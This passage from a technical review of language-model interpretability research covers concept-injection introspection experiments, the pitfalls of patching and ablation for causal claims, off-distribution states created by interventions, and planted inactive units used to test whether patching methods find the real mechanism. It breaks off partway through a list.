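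The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Removing all the carriers for the leading gate roughly doubled its activity, but removing only the highest-ranked ones had little effect on detection. Hundreds of thousands of features met the criteria for a carrier. Some responded to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept was granite, and others to interjections. The carriers may be better described as the many features that an injection happens to activate than as a distinct part of the model.

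### Heads that report a position

Zou, Sun and colleagues studied detection and location together in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). Their prompt lists ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model must answer with the label of the affected word or "none". They take the highest-scoring answer at the first output token, so the model can't use its own text as evidence and no second model has to judge the answer.

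They labelled the words with digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled, which gives six versions of the task. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column shows how often the model found a random direction of the same length when the labels were digits in order.

| Model | Concept located, digits in order | Concept located, six versions | "None" correct without injection, six versions | Random direction located |
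|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3 | 54.5 | 89.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 66.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 |

On average, all three models located concepts far more often than the 10 percent expected from guessing among the positions, but results varied widely between versions. With shuffled digits, Llama gave a false alarm in 87 percent of trials without an injection, when it should have answered "none".

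The injections were very large. In Gemma, the added direction was five times as long as the word's own state, so it nearly replaced that state. The model might therefore have been reacting as it would to an out-of-place word. Zou and colleagues checked this by putting the concept word itself into the list without an injection. The models picked out its position in at most 11 percent of trials.

Zou and colleagues take the models' failure with random directions as evidence against a general anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. The models were no more likely to report a position when a random direction was injected than when nothing was. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, and then kept only the 300 concepts from a large vocabulary that the models located most accurately. They did not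 select the random directions. The result shows that the models respond much more to some directions than to others, but not that they respond more to every concept than to noise.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible and found sets of 32 gate heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position. Patching these heads with their outputs from an injected run made the model report positions in a clean run, and patching in their clean-run outputs made it answer "none" despite an injection. In a later layer, one or two router heads influence which position the model names. These heads attend to the token just after the injected word, and redirecting their attention to another position tended to change the answer to that position.

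To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues injected the concept at a different position in each of two runs. They then patched a clean run with the gate heads' outputs from the first injected run and the router heads' outputs from the second. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 percent. When the gate heads kept their clean outputs, patching the router heads alone did not restore normal reporting.

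The gate heads differ from the gate features that Macar and colleagues describe. Those features are in feed-forward blocks and push the model towards answering "no" until an injection suppresses them, whereas an injection changes the gate heads' outputs in a way that favours a report. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much for their yes-or-no question. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings may be correct.

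### Information held and information reported

A model that answers wrongly may still have the information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a model reports with what a linear probe can read from its state. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, injected a direction into one of them at the first layer, and asked which one had changed. The probe predicted the changed sentence from the model's layer 24 state at the position just before its answer.

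| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3 percent | 11.1 percent (chance) |
| Final base model | 99.1 percent | 89.6 percent |

Early in training, a probe could easily read the location from the model's state, but the model's answers were no better than chance. Later training mostly taught the model to use this information in its answers. This happened without preference training, so the finding about DPO applies to yes-or-no detection, not to every report about a perturbation. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's also depends on the injection layer. When the injection was at layer 6 of the final base model, the probe was right 83.1 percent of the time and the model 37.7 percent.

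The probe had an advantage because it trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model saw no examples. But the probe also reached 37.2 percent before the model had any training, compared with 11.3 percent when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. In separate experiments on networks with random weights, a probe could still identify the sentence above chance after 256 further tokens of text. Even untrained attention heads spread a disturbance to later tokens, and disturbances at different positions leave different traces. Locating a change may therefore require only a simple readout of a trace that is always present. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task is weak evidence of whether a model could report on its reasoning. Their experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe.

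Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a wider gap. He changed internal values in eight open models, by methods that included scaling and adding noise, and asked the models whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Probes trained on the internal states of two of these models detected the change with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. The task was possible, because a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Ferrara had trained to report such changes correctly classified all 200 test trials, half of which had no change.

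How much a model reports also depends on which part of its answer researchers count. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention. Comparing the confidence levels distinguished a trial with an intervention from one without it 65 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. In trials where the two large models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in clean runs. Later layers reduced it again. Injections lowered this ratio on unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

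### Anomaly detection or introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that detecting injections does not amount to introspection in the strict sense. For them, an introspective report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain (privileged access), and it must rely on second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. Injection meets the first condition because the input text stays the same. But in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the answers can't show which one the model is reporting.

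To test whether models can tell an injected concept from one suggested by the prompt, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced the original pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but both also frequently labelled the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added manipulation through the text as an answer option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Llama was close to chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

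General anomaly detection predicts these results, but they don't rule out introspection, because an obsession prompt also changes the model's internal state. A model could correctly represent that a concept was unusually active without representing whether the text or an injection caused the activity. Singh and colleagues accept this point and add that a model could learn to distinguish the two sources without any second-order computation.

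The experiments with meaningless perturbations also favour anomaly detection, but they show that the detection is selective. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could detect noise with no concept in it. When Rubin and colleagues injected directions at layer 6, the final base model located random ones in 32.6 percent of trials and concepts in 42.8 percent, both well above chance (11 percent). Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to detect random directions in only 9 of 100 trials, even when their length matched that of a concept direction at four times the usual strength. The models in the ten-word task did not detect random directions at all. Part of the difference may come from how much text was disturbed, since the noise and the sentence injections affected every token of a sentence and the ten-word task changed only one. A detector that responds more to some directions than to others would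 fit all of these results.

The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as introspection. Lindsey names anomaly detection as a possible mechanism for the results, and Zou and colleagues consider it compatible with introspection as long as the report isn't a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. They cite the gate heads as evidence, because location information alone did not produce a report while those heads had their clean outputs. Singh and colleagues would also require the system to represent the state as its own. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state exceeds a certain length, which would be accurate and depend on the internal state but would not meet that requirement. A gate that opens when enough evidence of a disturbance has accumulated could work the same way.

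## Getting from an effect to a causal claim

When Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads their clean outputs during an injection, the model stopped reporting a position, and they concluded that these heads influence whether it reports one. Most perturbation studies reason in this way. Researchers change a part, see the output change, and infer what the part does. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

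1. The perturbation changed only what the researchers meant to change.
2. The model's ordinary mechanism still operates in the perturbed state.
3. A perturbation of equal size without the relevant content would not have had the effect.
4. The effect also occurs on prompts other than those tested.
5. Therefore, the part performs the named function when the model runs normally.

The more unusual the perturbed state is, the less likely the ordinary mechanism is to still operate. Control experiments can test whether an empty perturbation would have the same effect. An experiment with ordinary states and good controls can still change more than one thing or depend on its choice of prompts. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a part can affect an output without having the function that researchers attribute to it.

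### Changing only one thing

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code attached at the wrong place can ablate a different quantity from the intended one. In a typical transformer, the heads' results are joined into one long vector, which a matrix then mixes into the attention block's output. Zeroing one head's coordinates before this matrix removes that head, but zeroing the same coordinates after it removes a slice of every head's output and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place. Either operation can lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one the code performed.

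Even when the code is correct, an intervention can change several things at once, because one activation often carries several kinds of information. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model's state on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" may represent that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating the state removes all of this. Patching in the state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching in the state from an Italian translation changes only the language. But patching can't detect parts of the model that do the same thing on both prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads, patching will miss any part that represents only that the answer is a country.

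A patch that changes a single head's output still doesn't measure what that head contributes by itself. Take a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and an altered prompt, which lacks some of the information it needs. Breaking a head (also called noising) means running the clean prompt with the head's output from the altered one. Restoring it (denoising) means running the altered prompt with the head's output from the clean one. Let Y(head, rest) be the output score when the head's value comes from one prompt and the rest of the model runs on another. Then

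effect of breaking = Y(clean, clean) − Y(altered, clean)

effect of restoring = Y(clean, altered) − Y(altered, altered)

interaction = effect of breaking − effect of restoring

If the head contributed the same amount whatever the rest of the model was doing, restoring it and breaking it would have equal effects, and the interaction would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, with three different names in each altered prompt. Restoring the strongest name mover raised the logit difference by 2.575, but breaking it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. The head matters much less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, as expected if self-repair makes up for its loss.

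The heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Breaking them did harm, but restoring them had almost no effect, because their signal helps only if the rest of the model is also processing a prompt with a repeated name. The choice of experiment therefore determines which heads look important. Of the model's 144 heads, the strongest name mover ranked first by the effect of restoring it and twelfth by the effect of breaking it. Nine heads involved in detecting the repetition ranked in the top 26 by the effect of breaking them, but only one of them ranked that high by the effect of restoring it.

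Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature)

The two changes are distances between values on the clean and altered prompts. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from adding the two changes together. Halving both distances lowers the limit to a quarter if the curvature stays the same, so interactions should be small when the prompts are very similar. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings by breaking and by restoring had a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task with three different names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

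Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds to run a known program. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every part and every pair of inputs tested. A method can therefore do well on these models even if it can't handle the interactions in a trained model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as a sign that a part's importance depends on its context. They don't recommend subtracting it, because ranking heads by restoring alone would miss most of those that detect the repetition. For example, no single number can describe what the 118 heads outside the known circuit contribute. Breaking them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already broken.

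### Other prompts and other models

The choice of altered prompts can also affect whether a head looks important. When the altered prompts used three different names, one induction head in GPT-2 small ranked second of the 144 heads by how much patching it broke the model's behavior. When the altered prompts swapped the two names, that head and the other three induction heads in the circuit fell outside the top 26. A swapped prompt still repeats a name, so a head that signals repetition probably produces nearly the same output on the original and swapped prompts, and patching it changes little.

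Both rankings are correct. Comparing with three different names finds heads that respond to the repetition, while swapping the names finds heads that respond to which name is which. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend working out what each altered prompt changes and what it leaves alone. When looking for relevant parts, they recommend small differences between prompts. To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers should use a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested.

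Even a correct result about one model may not hold for another with the same architecture. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares two models trained from different random starting weights on the same retrieval task. In the first model, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 0.995 to 0.173, while ablating all 32 heads in two later layers lowered it only to 0.941. In the second model, ablating the same four heads also lowered accuracy, but ablating four heads in those later layers lowered it about as much. The second model was also more accurate on inputs unlike its training examples (0.66 against 0.33).

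### Breaking a working run and restoring a broken one

Saying that a part "performs" a function makes two claims. Mueller and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred otherwise. Restoring a part tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the right answer, and breaking it tests whether it is necessary to keep the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give opposite results for the same part.

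Suppose the answer depends on two heads, A and B. A head's signal is 1 if its output comes from the clean prompt and 0 if it comes from the altered prompt. In an AND arrangement, the model answers correctly only if both signals are 1. In an OR arrangement, one is enough. In the last two columns of the table, 1 means a correct answer.

| Run | A | B | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
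| Clean run with A broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered run with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND arrangement, breaking A ruins the answer, but restoring only A when both heads are broken does nothing because B is still missing. In the OR arrangement, breaking A does nothing because B is enough, but restoring only A when both are broken brings the answer back. The same is true of B. Researchers who only break heads will therefore find both heads in an AND arrangement and neither in an OR arrangement, and those who only restore heads will find the reverse. The interaction is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, and would be 0 if the signals added up.

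Heads form an AND arrangement when a later head needs the output of an earlier one, and an OR arrangement when they duplicate or back up one another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the score of "Prize". Breaking either the head or the neuron ruins the completion. If the altered prompt consists of random words, restoring the head doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does help, because its clean value already reflects everything computed before it. A successful restoration late in the network therefore shows that the necessary information is present by that point, but the model may have computed it earlier.

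Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small. They classed a connection between parts as AND if only breaking detected it, OR if only restoring did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections of the same class leading into the same part and measured the KL divergence on the Mary-and-John task. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

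Part of this result follows from the definitions, since OR connections are those that breaking fails to detect. The functions of the connected heads are more informative. OR connections into the same part came almost exclusively from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, which suggests that those heads are interchangeable. AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. The classification also depends on how many connections each test keeps. If breaking keeps far more than restoring, some additive connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the same number from each test, which reduces such errors but doesn't show that the model contains equal numbers of AND and OR connections.

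A negative interaction also isn't enough to show which heads back each other up, because it measures how a head depends on everything else in the model. A head that stands in for the name movers should become more important after they are broken. Vaidyanathan and colleagues broke the name movers in GPT-2 small and found almost no change in the importance of three of the four backup heads with negative interactions. Another backup head, whose interaction was close to zero, did become more important, with the effect of breaking it rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

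### Parts that everything needs

A part can be necessary for a task without doing anything specific to that task. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

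Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. No transistor is specialised for a game. They carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that many programs use. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that some of the 385 were specialised for Donkey Kong.

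Language models have parts with similarly general roles. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that three attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B belong to the circuits for all six tasks studied, which include addition, Boolean logic and the Mary-and-John task. Across the tasks, one of these heads gives an average of 76 percent of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attends to the digits in addition problems and to the names in Mary-and-John sentences. Someone who studied only one of those two tasks might call it an arithmetic head or a name head, depending on the task.

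Neuropsychologists use double dissociation to distinguish specific functions from general ones. If damage to part A impairs arithmetic but not grammar, arithmetic may simply be the harder task and be impaired first by any damage. A double dissociation also requires a part B whose damage impairs grammar but not arithmetic. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, because arithmetic would have to be both more and less fragile than grammar.

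*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a design that could reveal a double dissociation in a language model. It zero-ablates heads sensitive to a problem's content and, separately, heads sensitive to its abstract form. It measures the model's accuracy and how closely its answers resemble people's, and compares the results with those of ablating random heads. It also varies the number of ablated heads from none to half of the model's heads, which guards against choosing a number at which the two sets happen to look different.

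But the microprocessor also shows that a double dissociation doesn't establish specialisation. Disabling some transistors stops only one game and disabling others stops only a different one, although none of these transistors is specialised for a game. This may be because starting one game requires a calculation that starting another doesn't. Jonas and Kording suggest testing a processor on tasks that isolate a single operation, such as performing the same sum at every step. Such tasks are easy to identify for a chip, because engineers know its operations, but much harder to design for a language model.

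The measure of performance can also produce a false dissociation. A model that has lost all the information it needs for a two-choice task will still score about 50 percent. If it starts at 95 percent on one task and 60 percent on another, losing both abilities completely lowers its accuracy by 45 points on the first and only 10 on the second. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns about this lower limit and about the coarseness of accuracy near its maximum. It adds that an ablation's effect may replicate on new examples while its apparent specificity to one task does not.

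Even correctly matching parts to functions may explain little. In a parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few that have trouble only with video. All of these have a damaged video card, so the neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video. Similar studies locate the parts needed for the disks and the USB ports. But a map of these parts doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

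### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact is to change the weights of the layer that stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate each fact, they first added noise to the starting vectors of the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", which lowered the probability of the right answer. Then they restored clean feed-forward outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability came back.

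Next they used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts that restoring had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8 percent.

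ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and most of it probably came from the difference between that layer and the others. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for other factors to explain, but the restoration results still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the goal of the edit was to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is very close to the original restoration experiment.

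Hase and colleagues argue that restoring and editing measure different things, not that restoring gives false locations. Restoring shows where the model's state carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change in weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. The experiments covered short factual statements in English and two models small by current standards, so the relation between restoring and editing results could differ for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

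The result still weakens a common way of confirming where a model stores a fact. Researchers often edit the part they claim stores it and treat a changed answer as confirmation. If edits succeed almost everywhere, success at the predicted layer is very little evidence for the prediction. A stronger test would check whether edits at the predicted layer work better than equally large edits elsewhere.

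### Wording claims to fit the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers word their claims according to the kind of causal evidence they have. They adapt Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, and illustrate it with a model that refuses some requests:

| Evidence | Example | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
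|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's state | Refusal is decodable from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the model's refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works for other prompts |

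On this scheme, a patching experiment that alters a behaviour shows that researchers can change the behaviour through the patched heads. It doesn't show that the heads are necessary, because other routes may produce the same behaviour. It also doesn't justify calling them "the" circuit, which implies there is no other. Joshi and colleagues recommend both breaking and restoring the behaviour as a practical step towards stronger claims. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, carefully treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, not as an exact measure of their ordinary role.

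Moving from interventions to counterfactuals is easier in a language model than in medicine, because researchers can repeat a run exactly. Interpreting the resulting change is harder. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which honesty and formality always vary together. A direction computed from these texts could represent either, and repeating the intervention on the same texts won't show which. To tell them apart, researchers would need texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest.

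In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined how often published wording exceeds the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and graded their methods and wording. Of the 185 claims it could grade, 53.5 percent were worded in ways that could imply more than the method supported (95 percent interval 44 to 63). The most common case was a patching result described in words such as "encodes" or "the circuit".

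That percentage depends heavily on how one reads the wording. It was 41.9 percent when the same model graded the claims again with a single fixed prompt. Seven language models agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement). The grading gave papers no credit for hedges such as "may encode". Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the claims, not whether the findings are wrong.

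They also provide a checklist on which researchers state what they measured, what kind of evidence their method provides, what kind their claim needs, which alternatives remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. In the pilot study's guide for grading papers, "encodes" counts as one of the strongest claims, but the checklist lists "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only evidence of association. A description such as "zeroing these four heads lowered accuracy on these prompts" avoids the ambiguity.

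## Perturbed states the model never reaches on its own

When researchers infer a part's function from the effect of perturbing it, they assume that the model's ordinary mechanism still operates after the perturbation. The output alone can't confirm this, because a perturbed model may give exactly the predicted answer through a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on ordinary inputs but that the perturbation has switched on. This can happen when the perturbation creates an off-distribution state, an internal state unlike any that ordinary inputs produce.

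### A right answer from the wrong units

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example with only three hidden units. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden state h, and combines its values into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network returns its input, x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so changing h₁ has no effect. The output depends on h₂ with a weight of 2, but h₂ is 0 for every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

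Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and patch in the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Scaled to length 1, the direction is v = (0.707, 0.707, 0). The first state extends 0.707 along v and the second 3.536. Adding the difference, 2.828v, changes the first state by (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

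The output is 5, as if the input had been 5. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that v carries the input, but h₃, which normally carries it, is still 1. The two runs differ along v only because h₁ differs, and h₁ has no effect on the output. The output changes because patching along v also changes h₂. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), since h₂ is 0 in every ordinary run.

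Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₁ causally disconnected and one like h₂ dormant. If two runs differ by Δ along the disconnected direction, patching along a mixture of the two directions, at angle α to the disconnected one, moves the state by Δ cos α sin α along the dormant one. This movement is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals Δ/2. In the example, Δ is 4, so h₂ rises by 2.

### The same effect in GPT-2

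Feed-forward blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix turns them into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity therefore have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in GPT-2 small that encodes whether the repeated name in a Mary-and-John sentence came first or second. They used DAS, which learns a direction by training patches to produce the predicted answers. They ran it once on the hidden values of the layer 8 feed-forward block, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and once on the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the two names. At 100 percent, their logits would be equal on average.

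| What was patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The learned direction without its unread part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The unread part is whatever the output matrix ignores in the block, and whatever the three main name mover heads ignore in the stream. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the block but little of it in the stream. In the last row, patching the whole activation gave the block a state it actually reaches on the donor prompt, which slightly strengthened the right answer.

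When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction to patch, and patching it had an even stronger effect. The success of such a patch is therefore weak evidence of what the block has learned. The researchers expect this problem wherever one head passes information to a later head through the residual stream. Every feed-forward block in between receives the information, so its hidden values differ between prompts, and its output matrix can write to the direction that the later head reads.

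This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME edits closely resembled a change along one direction in a block's hidden activations. The change had almost no effect without the part of that direction that doesn't itself affect the block's output.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues describe these directions as an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common but reject the label. They argue that a network's states naturally vary along some directions that the next matrix ignores, so an accurate account of how the network represents something may include those directions. Removing the unread part would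 then rule out good explanations too.

They demonstrate this on h₃ in the three-unit network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching x = 5 into x = 1 along the read part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even h₃, the unit that carries the input, looks illusory.

However, the demonstration by Wu and colleagues depends on patching along the read part, which has length 0.45, without rescaling it. They note that the original code rescales it to length 1 and expect this to make the drop larger, but rescaling brings the output to exactly 5. The direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on a single combination of the hidden values and the read part of any direction lies along it. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

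The choice of coordinates is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues point out that if the hidden values are rotated, the same network computes x − x + x. Two of these three copies of the input cancel, and patching along (1, 1, 0) changes one of the cancelling copies. Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the small network favours one description over the other. They answer that heads and feed-forward blocks in a language model do recognisably different work, so their values can't be freely mixed. They also find it implausible that every block between two communicating heads contains cancelling copies of the signal, especially since random weights work just as well.

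The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Patching the block's direction made the model choose the wrong name on only 4.2 percent of prompts. Wu and colleagues got about 4 percent when they repeated the experiment, compared with 70 percent in the residual stream, and they regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several heads share this job, so a single part that removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Their separate experiment on facts is harder to defend, because they trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return the donor's answer.

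The GPT-2 experiment is evidence against the claim that the layer 8 block ordinarily carries the name's position, but not against the weaker claim that patching the direction can influence the answer.

### How perturbations leave the natural range

A patch can create an off-distribution state even when every value in it comes from an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, about 41 percent farther than the edge. They prove that the same can happen with any convex set of natural states except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

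They then compared perturbed and natural states for three methods:

- adding a difference of averages, in Llama 3 8B
- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, in the same model
- patching with Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many dimensions to replace, in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters

For each method, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance between perturbed and natural states, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The perturbed states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of earlier studies wrong.

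Whether pushing activations outside their natural range does harm depends on how later layers respond. Most claims are unaffected if the change makes no difference to those layers, for example because they use only the sign of a value and the patch changed only its size. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

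They show how an ordinary difference of averages can do the first of these. Their network reads a state with four coordinates through three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is above 0, and B otherwise. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). On these four states, u₁ or u₂ produces every A answer and u₃ is always 0. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

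Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This makes u₁ and u₂ 0 and u₃ 0.5, so the network outputs A only through u₃, which no ordinary input activates. Adding the same difference to the second B state also produces A, but through u₁. The same vector can therefore succeed through an ordinary unit on one input and through a normally inactive unit on another, and both would count toward a success rate.

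In an extended version of the network, another signal can make it answer C. In ordinary runs, that signal doesn't change the answer at a strength of 1, but after the push it does at any strength above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would see the expected answer A and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Grant and colleagues also propose a way to make DAS produce more natural states. A patch is meant to give one variable the donor's value and leave the others unchanged. The researcher averages natural states that have this combination of values and penalises DAS for creating patched states far from the average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent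 either way. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. A patched state can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway, so the penalty lowers the risk but doesn't show whether a particular patch succeeded for the right reason.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which patches succeed through hidden pathways, so there is no way to score a test for such patches. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding such pathways themselves to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

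Each planted unit reads a later feed-forward block's input x along a direction u:

a = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. If that value is 3.0 and b is 3.2, the unit outputs 0 on every test prompt, but it outputs 0.8 if a perturbation raises the reading to 4.0. The model's answers to the unperturbed prompts therefore stay the same. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four kinds of pathway:

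- **Silent:** new units that write directly to the output scores.
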